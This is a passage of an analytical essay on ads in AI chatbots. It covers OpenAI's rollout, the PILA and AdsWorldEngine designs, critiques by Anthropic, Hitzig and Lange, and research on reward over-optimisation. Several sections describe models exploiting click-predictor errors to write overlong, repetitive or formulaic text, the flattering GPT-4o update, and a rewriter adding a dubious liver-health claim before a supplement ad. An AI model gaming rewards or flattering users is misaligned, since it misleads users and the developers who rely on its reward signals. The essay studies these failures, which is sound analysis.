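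But user value also has to be measured. Models that predict clicks and conversions (purchases or sign-ups after a click) feed into the choice of ad, and OpenAI has said a click can potentially be a "meaningful signal" that an ad was relevant and helped someone. The man with the damp bedroom sent that signal when he clicked on the purifier. Separation therefore leaves the ad selector as open to proxy gaming as any other advertising system, and only confines the results to the ad slot. In the traffic analysis, for example, a user planning a trip to Beijing got a poorly matched ad for home delivery of Chinese food, but could ignore it.

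### The spread of ads in chatbots

OpenAI began its American test on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It asked some early advertisers to commit at least $200,000, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game*. On 26 March the company cited steady trust and few dismissed ads as grounds for expanding to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had also launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

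At the end of August, OpenAI reported that most campaigns now bid for clicks or later outcomes. By October the platform had over 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and operated in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Google insisted in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). But its reports to advertisers cover searches made through AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search engine that answer with generated text, so advertisers do reach people there. Perplexity put its ad business on hold in the autumn of 2025.

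Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant and has published an unusually detailed account of a system for choosing them. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes training the answering model on ad revenue or letting it write ads into its answers. Zhao and colleagues did both with their model, but only in simulation.

### PILA: a second model that rewrites the answer

Ads can still appear inside an answer when the answering model is kept apart from advertising. *PILA* argues that a model asked both to help and to sell may help less well. Its method leaves the main model frozen and has it write an answer without ads. A small second model then receives the question, the answer, the advertiser's name and the ad copy. It rewrites the answer to include the ad and puts a tag at each end of the sponsored passage. The main model receives no information about the ad.

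To produce training data, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write answers with and without an ad and score them. It kept 10,014 of 24,883 attempts, and a smaller model paraphrased these to bring the total to about 25,000. The rewriter learned to imitate these examples. A later Claude model graded the results from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence and the effectiveness of the ad.

Across seven commercial models, the average grade was 17% higher when a separate rewriter with 4 billion parameters added the ad than when the models were told to add it themselves, and 18% higher with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter. This supports separating answering from advertising. However, both versions contain an ad, so the gain doesn't show how much a reader loses compared with the original answer.

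PILA also has a dial for the strength of the advertising, ρ, which works without retraining:

new probability ∝ trained probability × (trained probability ÷ untrained probability)^ρ

An operator short of revenue could raise ρ in an afternoon, making the rewriter favour sales phrases more strongly. Suppose the trained rewriter would continue with a sales phrase 60% of the time and a neutral one 40%, while the same model before training would have chosen them 30% and 70% of the time. The probability of the sales phrase is 60% with ρ at 0, 84% at 1 and 95% at 2. In tests with ρ from 0 to 4, every increase lowered the grades for relevance and coherence, while the ad's grade rose at first and then partly fell back.

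A label based on the tags would cover the pitch for a product but could miss the text written to lead up to it. In one example, a user asked how "liver qi stagnation", a diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, comes about, and the ad was for a liver supplement. The rewriter kept the explanation and added a section claiming that Chinese and Western medicine agree that the liver is the body's "command center" for energy and detoxification. The opening tag comes only after that claim. The researchers present this lead-in as a success, and the grader gave the version containing it 4.2 for relevance, against 3.5 for the version that moved abruptly to the product.

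The rewriter produces the text that the user reads, which makes it an answering model too. Its training examples had to pass a test that partly measured how well the ad worked. If an operator later trained it on clicks, ad income would shape the reply directly, and freezing the main model wouldn't prevent this. PILA has one advantage over a single model trained on both aims, because the operator still has the original answer and could compare it with the rewritten one or show readers both.

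### AdsWorldEngine: a controller that decides when to show ads

Microsoft's design leaves the assistant's answer unchanged. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a component called the Opportunity Gate, which reads the conversation, including the finished answer, and decides whether ads should appear beside it. If they should, an orchestrator (separate from OpenAI's system of the same name) searches for ads and picks three.

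People labelled 30,000 conversations to train the gate, following written guidelines that could be strict. For example, one user wanted a child-friendly camping resort with cabins and air conditioning, but the label was "no ads" because the user was looking for information. Training then rewarded the gate as follows.

| | Gate shows ads | Gate shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Label: ads belong here | +1 | −1 |
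| Label: no ads | −2 | +1 |

The scores in the table determine how high the gate's estimate of the probability that ads belong, *q*, should be before it shows them. Showing ads has an expected score of *q* − 2(1 − *q*), and holding back has an expected score of (1 − *q*) − *q*, so showing is better when *q* is above 60%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%, so the heavier penalty for a false trigger raises it by only ten points. Raising the threshold to 90% would require a false-trigger penalty of −17.

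The heavier penalty for showing ads where none belong could also vanish during training. The method compares several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of four attempts are right and no ads belong, the right attempts score 1 and the wrong ones −2, which puts the right ones 1.5 above the average. Where ads do belong, the wrong attempts score −1, so the right ones are only 1 above it. The usual version of the method then divides by the spread of the scores, which turns both figures into 1 and penalises the two mistakes equally. Zuo and colleagues leave out this division, which preserves the difference.

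The trained gate found the same share of valid openings as GPT-5 working from a written prompt, with a 39% lower false-trigger rate. A version trained only to imitate labelled examples cut false triggers by 75% but found 17% fewer valid openings. When a user asked which shade of concealer would suit her, GPT-5 triggered ads because concealer is something people buy. The trained gate did not, because she had asked for advice that the assistant could give.

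The orchestrator's reward measures the relevance and variety of the three ads but not revenue. After three rounds of training, relevance was 82% higher than in Microsoft's existing system and variety was 63% higher. But the same judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, so some of the gain may be proxy gaming. The orchestrator always picks three ads, even if only one fits.

In a 20-day test in Copilot, the share of traffic that carried ads rose by 74% and "revenue per mille" (per thousand) rose by 22%. Zuo and colleagues do not say what the thousand refers to. If it is all answers, each answer with ads earned about 30% less than before. If it is ads shown, total revenue roughly doubled. Either way, a gate designed to avoid intrusive ads let through far more ads than the old system. Perhaps the old system missed many good opportunities to show ads, but the published results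 of the live test include no measure of whether users were better or worse off.

Revenue could easily be added to this design. The component that scores the ads can account for the interests of advertisers and the platform without any new architecture, though Zuo and colleagues have so far left those interests out of the orchestrator's reward. If they were included, the orchestrator would learn to choose ads that bring in more revenue, and the gate might also learn to favour revenue if its labels changed. Neither can alter the answer, but the gate opens when the assistant has mentioned "concrete options", so an answer that names products is worth more to the platform than one that doesn't.

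### How ad income could still reach the answering model

A company that keeps its answering model separate from advertising still has to choose which version of the model to release. Suppose it trains two candidates for each release, neither of them on ad income, and their answers differ by chance in how much they earn. If it always releases the higher earner, earnings rise by an average of 0.56 standard deviations per release. After twelve releases, each built on the last winner, selection alone would have raised earnings by almost seven standard deviations.

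OpenAI may consider ad revenue when it chooses between models, but this is not documented. Documents do show that the company tracks trust, relevance and overall experience as it rolls out ads, and uses these measures to decide whether to expand the rollout. The newsletter Tech Rundown sees a warning in OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, whose testing tools imitate those Facebook used to find out how many ads users would tolerate. This is weak evidence, because software companies routinely test new versions on live users.

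OpenAI has replied that it would protect trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports this commitment from Samantha Jacobson, who handles the company's monetisation partnerships. But a company could keep that promise and still use revenue to choose between two versions of a model, because they will often look equally trustworthy within the noise of a test.

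Ads could also affect training through user feedback. Suppose an irritating ad lowers the rating of the answer above it by 0.1, and ads appear under half of the answers that name products but only a tenth of the others. Ratings would then fall by an average of 0.05 for answers that name products and 0.01 for the rest. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to mark down answers for naming products, even though the ads caused this extra drop. If users liked the ads, it would learn to favour such answers.

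OpenAI says that users can dismiss an ad and explain why, and that it uses this feedback to improve the ads. It has not documented whether ratings from conversations with ads also train the answering model, and the principles cover this only through the general promise to optimise answers for helpfulness. A company could prevent ads from influencing the model through ratings by training only on ratings from its ad-free tiers, but it would then learn mostly from paying users.

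Ads appear under answers, so longer use creates more space for them. At $25 per thousand views, the low end of ChatGPT's early prices, each view earns 2.5 cents. If one answer in five carries an ad (an invented rate), an extra answer earns half a cent on average. If 100 million users each asked one more question a week, that would bring in about $26 million a year. A model that ends its replies with a tempting follow-up question could earn that without mentioning a product.

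OpenAI has been most explicit on this route. It has a principle about time spent, and Awan told AdExchanger that the company isn't using ads to keep people on the platform longer or scrolling more. AdExchanger reported in June that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wants the ads judged by whether they help people get things done. These statements address the usual criticism of social media, but ad space also grows with the number of messages and return visits, which are different from time spent. A model could therefore shorten each visit and still create more ad space by bringing people back more often.

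Users of the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. This choice affects how much they can ask, but there is no sign that it changes the answers they get.

Answers might also drift towards topics that suit advertising. David Dugan, OpenAI's head of global ads solutions, told reporters that about 20% of ChatGPT queries have direct commercial intent, according to Marketing Dive. The other 80% are harder to match with ads, although OpenAI's engineers point out that a person asking how to format a résumé may see an ad for a graphic design service. An answer about poor sleep is easier to match with an ad if it discusses mattresses than if it recommends a regular bedtime. Microsoft's paper documents that an ad system can respond to the content of an answer. It is only a possibility that the answering model would learn to favour content that suits ads, and this would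 require some pressure from the choice between versions of the model, from feedback or from a push for longer use.

Sponsors' material already appears in ChatGPT in a more visible form. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with an agent that answers from a product feed or help centre chosen by the brand, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes. The user has to click first, so the ordinary answer stays separate. That separation would weaken if ChatGPT later drew on the agent's replies when the user asked for neutral advice, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does.

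Awan said in The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026) that he wants ads to become "very native" in both experience and ranking, and OpenAI has advertised for engineers to work with its research staff on formats that "feel native" to ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" can describe an ad that matches the look of the page, so this wording is not evidence of a plan to write ads into answers.

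An outsider could look for drift towards promoting products by asking successive versions of ChatGPT the same non-commercial questions and counting the products mentioned in the replies. Comparing the free and paid tiers would be a poor test if the same model serves both, because any influence of advertising on its training would also affect the answers given to subscribers who pay to avoid ads.

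## The view that an assistant should not be funded by advertising

A company that keeps advertising separate from its assistant's answers does so under its own rule, which it can change. Even under that rule, the company decides which model to release, which topics count as sensitive and where the next kind of ad will appear. Each decision can slightly favour income without breaking the rule. Critics who want no advertising at all argue that answers free of advertising influence today are evidence only about the decisions made so far, because the company still has the same reason to decide differently next year.

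### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think* on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its ads. In it, Anthropic promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude will not mention third-party products that users did not ask about.

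Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ad income would go through the possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one funded by ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. This worry applies most directly to ads that shape the answer, which OpenAI's principles forbid. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* reports that Altman made this point about the Super Bowl commercials Anthropic ran at the same time. He called them "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed.

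Anthropic's written statement also objects to ads kept separate from the assistant's answers, because the company would earn more when people spend longer with the assistant or return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

Anthropic adds that developers don't yet understand well how a model turns the goals set for it into behaviour, so an ad-based system could have unpredictable results. This is a good reason not to train on ad revenue, but a weaker one against an ad system that plays no part in the model's training. Finally, Anthropic argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once they enter revenue targets, citing the history of ad-supported products in general terms.

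Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI and is also good marketing. In its statement, Anthropic concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that other companies may reasonably decide differently.

### Hitzig's warning about later versions

Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how its models were built and priced, resigned the week the company began testing ads. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her New York Times essay as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she says she doesn't consider ads immoral and expects the first version to follow OpenAI's principles. She doubts that later versions will, because the company is building a business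 with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but it later ended the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. This single case, chosen because it went badly, shows that promises to users can erode in this way, but not how often they do.

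The argument also depends on whether companies ever restore a rule they have loosened. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each quarter of loosening a rule under revenue pressure, and never restores it. The rule then has a 36% chance of lasting five years. If the company instead has a 15% chance each quarter of restoring a loosened rule, perhaps after public criticism, the rule is in force about 75% of the time in the long run.

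The record since February is short. OpenAI has taken its ads abroad, and in October it extended them to image generation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*. This fits Anthropic's claim that advertising expands, but OpenAI can expand its advertising without breaking its rules, and there is no documented case of it letting an advertiser influence an answer.

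Hitzig's other objection would apply even if ads never influenced the chatbot's answers. People have told chatbots about their medical fears, marriages and beliefs about God, partly because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda. OpenAI picks ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Advertisers never see the conversations, but an ad can still exploit what a user confided if the system that chose the ad has processed it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's safeguards include software that judges whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. This may protect people, but it also means that the company must detect vulnerability in order to place ads.

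### Altman's change of position

Altman made many of these arguments himself in 2024. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he said he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew that advertisers did not influence its answers. He expected ad-funded products to get worse in a world with AI, and thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads. At Harvard that year, he said ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's and called them a last resort, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). Google's founders also criticised advertising before adopting it. In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page argued that search engines funded by ads would tend to favour advertisers (Ara, 2025).

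Altman's tone on ads softened during 2025. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* quotes him as saying that he loved Instagram's ads because they had shown him things he would never have found. According to Search Engine Journal, in November he still thought it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a better place in ChatGPT's recommendations. By January 2026 he was arguing for ads on the grounds that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it.

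Altman broke no promise, since he had told Fridman that he was biased against ads but was not ruling them out. He has also consistently rejected the outcome he called dystopian in 2024, in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. But his liking for Instagram's ads doesn't answer his own point about incentives, because a business can show one person a useful ad and still gain from keeping everybody scrolling. Money is a likelier explanation for his change of position. Olson (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in 2025. Since Altman's open dislike of ads gave way within two years, critics can fairly ask how long OpenAI's principles about ads will last.

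### The argument from fiduciary duty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer of an assistant can be a fiduciary to its users.

- The developer controls features that affect users' welfare, including the model's training, memory and personality.
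- Users cannot check how the developer uses this control. They can change a few settings, reveal less or leave.
- Over weeks and months, users come to rely on the assistant and tell it more about themselves.
- The developer has designed the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and so has undertaken to act in the user's interest.
- Anyone who has given such an undertaking owes loyalty, and breaches it by deciding on a conflicted basis, even if no harm follows.
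- The developer has a commercial interest in keeping users engaged, and can serve that interest through the features it controls.

It follows that the developer has a conflict of interest whenever engagement and the user's welfare come apart.

Control alone would not create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have power over their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries. An undertaking is also needed, and Lange holds that a product's design can create one whatever the terms of service say. A man who asks a chatbot one question about a damp bedroom has probably not entered a fiduciary relationship, but he probably has if he has used the same assistant for months, with his own instructions and a store of personal details.

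Lange supports the claim about harm with the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary is entitled to a decision that the trustee's own profit did not influence. Likewise, an assistant's good answers don't clear its developer. Better training can improve the answers, but the developer keeps its financial interest and its control over the assistant, so it faces the same conflict in its next decision.

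Loyalty requires training on signals that track the user's benefit, so those signals create no conflict of interest. Lange treats satisfaction scores mainly as a matter of competence, unless the developer knows that they mislead and leaves them alone because correcting them would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or monetisation do create a conflict, which the developer must eliminate if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model and by letting independent reviewers check the training. If that also fails, the developer must stop the conflicted activity.

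A defender of ads would most likely deny that the commercial interest affects the features that matter. Lange thinks the conflict is harder to neutralise for an assistant than for a financial adviser. The adviser's commission is at least distinct from her advice, whereas in commercial assistants the engagement measure is closely tied to what training optimises. OpenAI would reply that it doesn't optimise for time spent and keeps ads out of its answers, so its ad business is more like a commission paid to somebody in another department. If that is true, separation is a way of neutralising the conflict. But ad income could still influence the choice between two versions of a model, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. Independent review would give the defender's denial some support.

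Another possible reply relies on the theory, held by some legal scholars, that fiduciary duties are only the terms both sides would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, a user who would gladly accept labelled ads in return for a free assistant has no complaint about them. Lange mentions this theory without trying to settle the dispute over it. The reply works well for ads that people can see, but nobody can agree to an influence on training that they don't know about.

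Even if every premise holds, the argument does not rule out advertising. Lange says loyalty requires that commercial interest not come before the user's, "and not that it be absent". An ad-funded assistant could therefore meet this standard if the company neutralised the conflict of interest, and an ad-free assistant could fail it if its developer trained it to keep subscribers.

### Access for people who would not pay

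Ads fund access for people who would not subscribe. According to Tom's Guide, Altman replied to Anthropic that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has total users in the United States. Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI has to reach billions who cannot pay for subscriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025 that only about 5% of users paid. Hitzig accepts much of this. She points out that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month, and that Claude's no-ads policy covers an audience a small fraction the size of ChatGPT's.

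This reply shows that refusing ads can leave people with little money worse off. Someone who would otherwise run out of messages is probably better off with a good assistant and a labelled ad. But the Texans in Altman's comparison were using ChatGPT before it had ads, so the figure shows how many people value free access, not that ads made it possible. The stronger version of his point is that somebody has to keep paying for their access.

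So far, ads bring in little money per user. An income of $1 billion a year, spread over the more than 1 billion weekly users OpenAI counts, comes to less than a dollar each. A subscription to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid tier, brings in $96 a year. Ad income per user will probably rise, since the ads were only half a year old and had not reached every country.

Hitzig's alternative is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for valuable work pay a surcharge that funds free access. She compares it to the fund that telecom carriers pay into to keep phone lines affordable in rural America. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with revenue of over $20 billion a year, according to Search Engine Journal, and a 5% surcharge on $20 billion would replace the present ad income if no customer left. If ads grew to a third of all revenue, the surcharge on everything else would have to be 50%. The law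 also requires all telecom carriers to contribute, whereas an AI company that added a surcharge on its own would lose customers to cheaper rivals.

Hitzig's other proposals would allow ads but take some decisions away from the company. One is a board that includes independent experts and users' representatives, with binding power over which conversations may be used to target ads. Another is a trust or cooperative that holds users' data and has a legal duty to act for them. The case for free access doesn't count against either proposal.

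### Subscriptions and retention

Companies funded by subscriptions also want people to come back. Suppose a subscription is $20 a month and 90% of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $200. If the renewal rate rises to 95%, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and pays $400. A company could raise the rate by making the assistant more useful, or by making people feel that they cannot do without it.

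Lange's argument covers this case because it treats retention measures as a conflict regardless of who pays. Lange also observes that flattery arises wherever developers train on human approval, whatever their revenue model. OpenAI's history supports the reply, since the update that made GPT-4o so flattering came nine months before the company announced ads. Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users, and thinks it probably did so by making the model more flattering.

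The reply therefore defeats any claim that dropping ads would remove the pressure for engagement, but it doesn't show that the pressure is equal with and without ads. Under a flat subscription, an extra message uses the company's computing time and brings in nothing unless it affects renewal, while under advertising each extra message is another chance to show an ad. Advertising also brings a third party into the conversation who wants the user to buy something.

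### A company's own products

An assistant without ads can still promote its maker's products. Anthropic's pledge covers advertisers and third-party placements but does not mention Anthropic's own products. A user might ask Claude which AI subscription to buy, or whether a task needs the more expensive plan, and Anthropic gains more from some answers than from others. Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive" is to give a helpful answer is true of its examples of running shoes, mortgages and restaurants, but too strong as a general statement.

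The temptation to self-promote covers far fewer subjects than advertising does. People who ask Claude about Claude can guess where the bias might lie, while an advertiser could have an interest in almost any question about shopping, travel or health. The reply shows that a no-ads policy should also cover self-promotion, but it is no reason to allow other companies' promotion as well.

### Ads or any income tied to use

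Opponents of advertising object both that income grows with use and that the money comes from outsiders who care what the user does next. Some ways of charging raise only one of these objections.

| Source of income | Gain from one more message | Gain from an answer that leads to a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Ads beside the answer, paid by the click | Another chance to show an ad | A click, if the ad matches |
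| Commission on purchases | None directly | A share of the price |
| Flat subscription | None, unless it affects renewal | None |
| Payment per use | The price of the message | None |

Payment per use rewards long conversations at least as directly as advertising does, and OpenAI already sells access to its models this way. An objection based only on engagement incentives therefore also applies to payment per use, although customers who pay by the message can see what a long answer costs and have a reason to stop.

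In 2025 Altman suggested taking a commission of about 2% when someone buys a product found through ChatGPT's research tool, and never taking money to change a product's placement. This would treat competing sellers alike, but OpenAI would still earn more when people buy more. It would earn $6 if a user bought a $300 air purifier, and nothing if ChatGPT advised the user to look for a leaking pipe instead.

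The objection to advertising itself is that someone other than the user is paying, and it also applies to commissions. The objection to engagement applies to every business that earns more when people use its product more. A no-ads policy addresses the first objection, and users can check that it is kept because they would notice ads in Claude. Anthropic could drop the policy, and says only that it would be open about its reasons. Users would find it much harder to notice if Anthropic began training Claude on renewal rates.

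## Whether training exploits errors in the click predictor

An operator that includes ad revenue in the reward depends on a click predictor, and every predictor makes mistakes. Training could teach the answering model to write whatever the predictor overrates. This danger is part of the case for separation, and the case for a single reward holds only if the danger is small.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

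Zhao and colleagues connect their reward to their objective by assuming that the predictor is right on average for any version of the answering model. For any given reply, one possible version always writes that reply, so the assumption requires the predictor to be exactly right about every reply. Fitting to click logs is meant to produce calibration, which is a much weaker property. A calibrated predictor can rate one reply 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, as long as such errors cancel across the replies that get the same score.

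Picking the best-scoring reply means the errors no longer average out. Suppose the model writes five replies to a question, all with the same true value, and the predictor's errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 reward points. With a bid of 100, an error of 20 points means misjudging the click rate by 20 percentage points, which isn't extreme. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply is overrated by about 23 points. With ten replies the figure is 31 points, and with a hundred it is 50.

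LLM-Auction also compares five replies per question, and it uses a margin of 10 points for counting a reply as worse than the best. In the example, the winner beats even the runner-up by 13 points on average, so differences due entirely to error would often exceed that margin.

Errors in the click predictor do the most harm when they are tied to something the model can repeat, such as a phrase or a certain length, because the same error then raises the reward on question after question. Random errors would do limited harm, because a reply that wins by luck on one question teaches the model little that helps on the next, and the effects would mostly cancel over 12,000 training questions. Errors also matter more when bids are high. Overrating a click rate by 10 percentage points adds 1 point to the reward when the bid is 10 and 10 points when the bid is 100, so an error of the same size raises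 the reward most for the highest bidders.

If the replies differ in true value, picking the best-scoring one still helps, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for true values and errors that are both normally distributed, with errors that average zero:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

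A reply's expected lead in true value is its lead in score multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the true values and *E* the variance of the errors. If both have a standard deviation of 20, half of the lead in score is real. The best-scoring of five replies then leads the average by about 33 points in score and about 16 in true value. Under this formula, picking a reply with a higher score never lowers the expected true value. If true value falls as training goes on, there must be another cause, or the errors must follow a different distribution from the one the formula assumes.

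### Text unlike anything in the log

When training exploits errors in the click predictor, the usual cause is that the trained model no longer writes the kind of text the predictor learned from. Suppose that, in the log, ads mentioning free returns get clicks 6% of the time and other ads 4%, mainly because shops that offer free returns sell better-known brands. A predictor that has learned this is calibrated on the log, but a model trained on its scores will mention free returns wherever it can. The predictor will still forecast 6% for the new ads, but readers will click 4% of the time because they cared about the brands.

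Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, perhaps because informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to always score longer answers higher. The researchers had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

To follow the whole course of this effect, they ran a simulation in which the true reward was known. A reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of human judges, and its scores counted as true by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and the researchers optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the score being optimised went on climbing. They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model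 and fitted one curve for each of two methods, with *a* and *b* as constants:

picking the best of *n* answers: true reward = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d* · (*a* − *b* · ln *d*)

The constant *a* sets how fast the model improves at first, and *b* sets how strongly the gains reverse. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, the first curve peaks at a true reward of 1 when *d* is 2. When *d* reaches 4, the reward is back to zero and the model is no better than before training. Beyond that it is worse. The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000.

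Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mostly to the shift to unfamiliar text, and think that selecting on random error mainly reduces *a*. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models did little better than chance. They also expect these laws to break down if models become able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs could not do.

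### What newer work confirms and revises

These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with current models and a judge of 70 billion weights. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely push a model, given the number of labelled comparisons behind its reward model. Their theory treats training as choosing among normally distributed values on the evidence of imperfect comparisons, and gives a ceiling:

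gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) } )

*K* is the KL divergence from the starting model, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. While *K* is the smaller of the two terms, the ceiling rises with its square root, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once *K* passes the second term, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the ceiling stops rising at a *K* of 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would move that point to 11.0 and raise the ceiling's maximum by only about 12%.

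Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons (*M*) from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that each reward model could deliver. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the two are practically indistinguishable. Growth in proportion to the data explained only 57%. The slow growth persisted with larger reward models and when noise flipped a third of the labels.

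The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per question instead of training a language model. The results are therefore better evidence of how much optimisation a reward model can support than of how a language model behaves once training moves it beyond that pool. The researchers also cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, the method that LLM-Auction uses.

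Clicks are a different kind of data from comparisons. But if they follow a similar law, a hundred times more clicks of the same kind would allow only a little more training before the model began to exploit the predictor's errors, so a platform couldn't rely on the size of its logs to prevent this.

### AdLlama, a test on Facebook

The best field evidence comes from Meta, where Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama to write ad copy (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). AdLlama suggests variations on a text the advertiser enters, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. Meta's system then favours the versions that perform best.

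They trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ad texts. Advertisers had tested both texts in each pair for the same ad, with the same image and target audience, and the text with the higher CTR counted as preferred. They also tried a model that predicted each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. An auction needs an accurate CTR prediction for each ad, whereas this kind of training mostly needs the right ranking, so the best predictor for selling ad space may be the wrong one to use in training.

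On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unreliable labels limit how high this figure could be. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each has been shown 2,000 times, the minimum for inclusion, chance alone would put the weaker text ahead nearly 30% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore agree with the labels on only about 70% of such pairs. A small advantage can still be valuable if the language model applies it to every ad it writes, but a predictor this weak also makes many errors that training could exploit.

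The model started to exploit errors in the click predictor. It tended to write overlong ads, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted points for length. Training reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They think the likely cause was over-optimisation, citing Gao and colleagues for the term. To deal with the problem, they chose which saved version of the model to release using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human preference labels.

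The 6.7% rise in CTR that Barro and colleagues cite comes from a trial of the released version of AdLlama. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads, and the trial covered about 640,000 ad variations. The adjusted CTR was roughly 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, and the unadjusted figures were 3.44% and 3.04%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the 6.7% rise from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

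Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also gave Meta's system more versions to choose from, which may account for part of the higher CTR.

AdLlama shows that a developer can train on a weak predictor, notice the text getting worse, stop, and still gain real clicks. The trial didn't test a version trained for longer, so it doesn't show how much stopping early helped. Advertisers were also a safeguard, because the model's text could run only after an advertiser selected it. When a model writes ads into its answers, no advertiser selects the text before the reader sees it. The trial measured clicks and advertisers' behaviour, but not whether people were glad they had clicked.

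### RELATE and the repeated phrases

Baidu, the Chinese search company, encountered another form of the problem. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search ads, with a reward based on the predicted chance that showing an ad leads to a click and then a conversion. They observed that models trained this way overuse a limited set of high-scoring expressions and converge on the same words, phrases and sentence templates.

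Their experiments, which added one part of the reward at a time, show how much this matters. The table gives the results after 150 training steps. The conversion figures are predictions, and the other two scores run from 0 (poor) to 1 (good).

| Parts of the reward | Predicted conversion | Diversity | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
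| + predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + penalty for common phrases | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + accuracy, relevance and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
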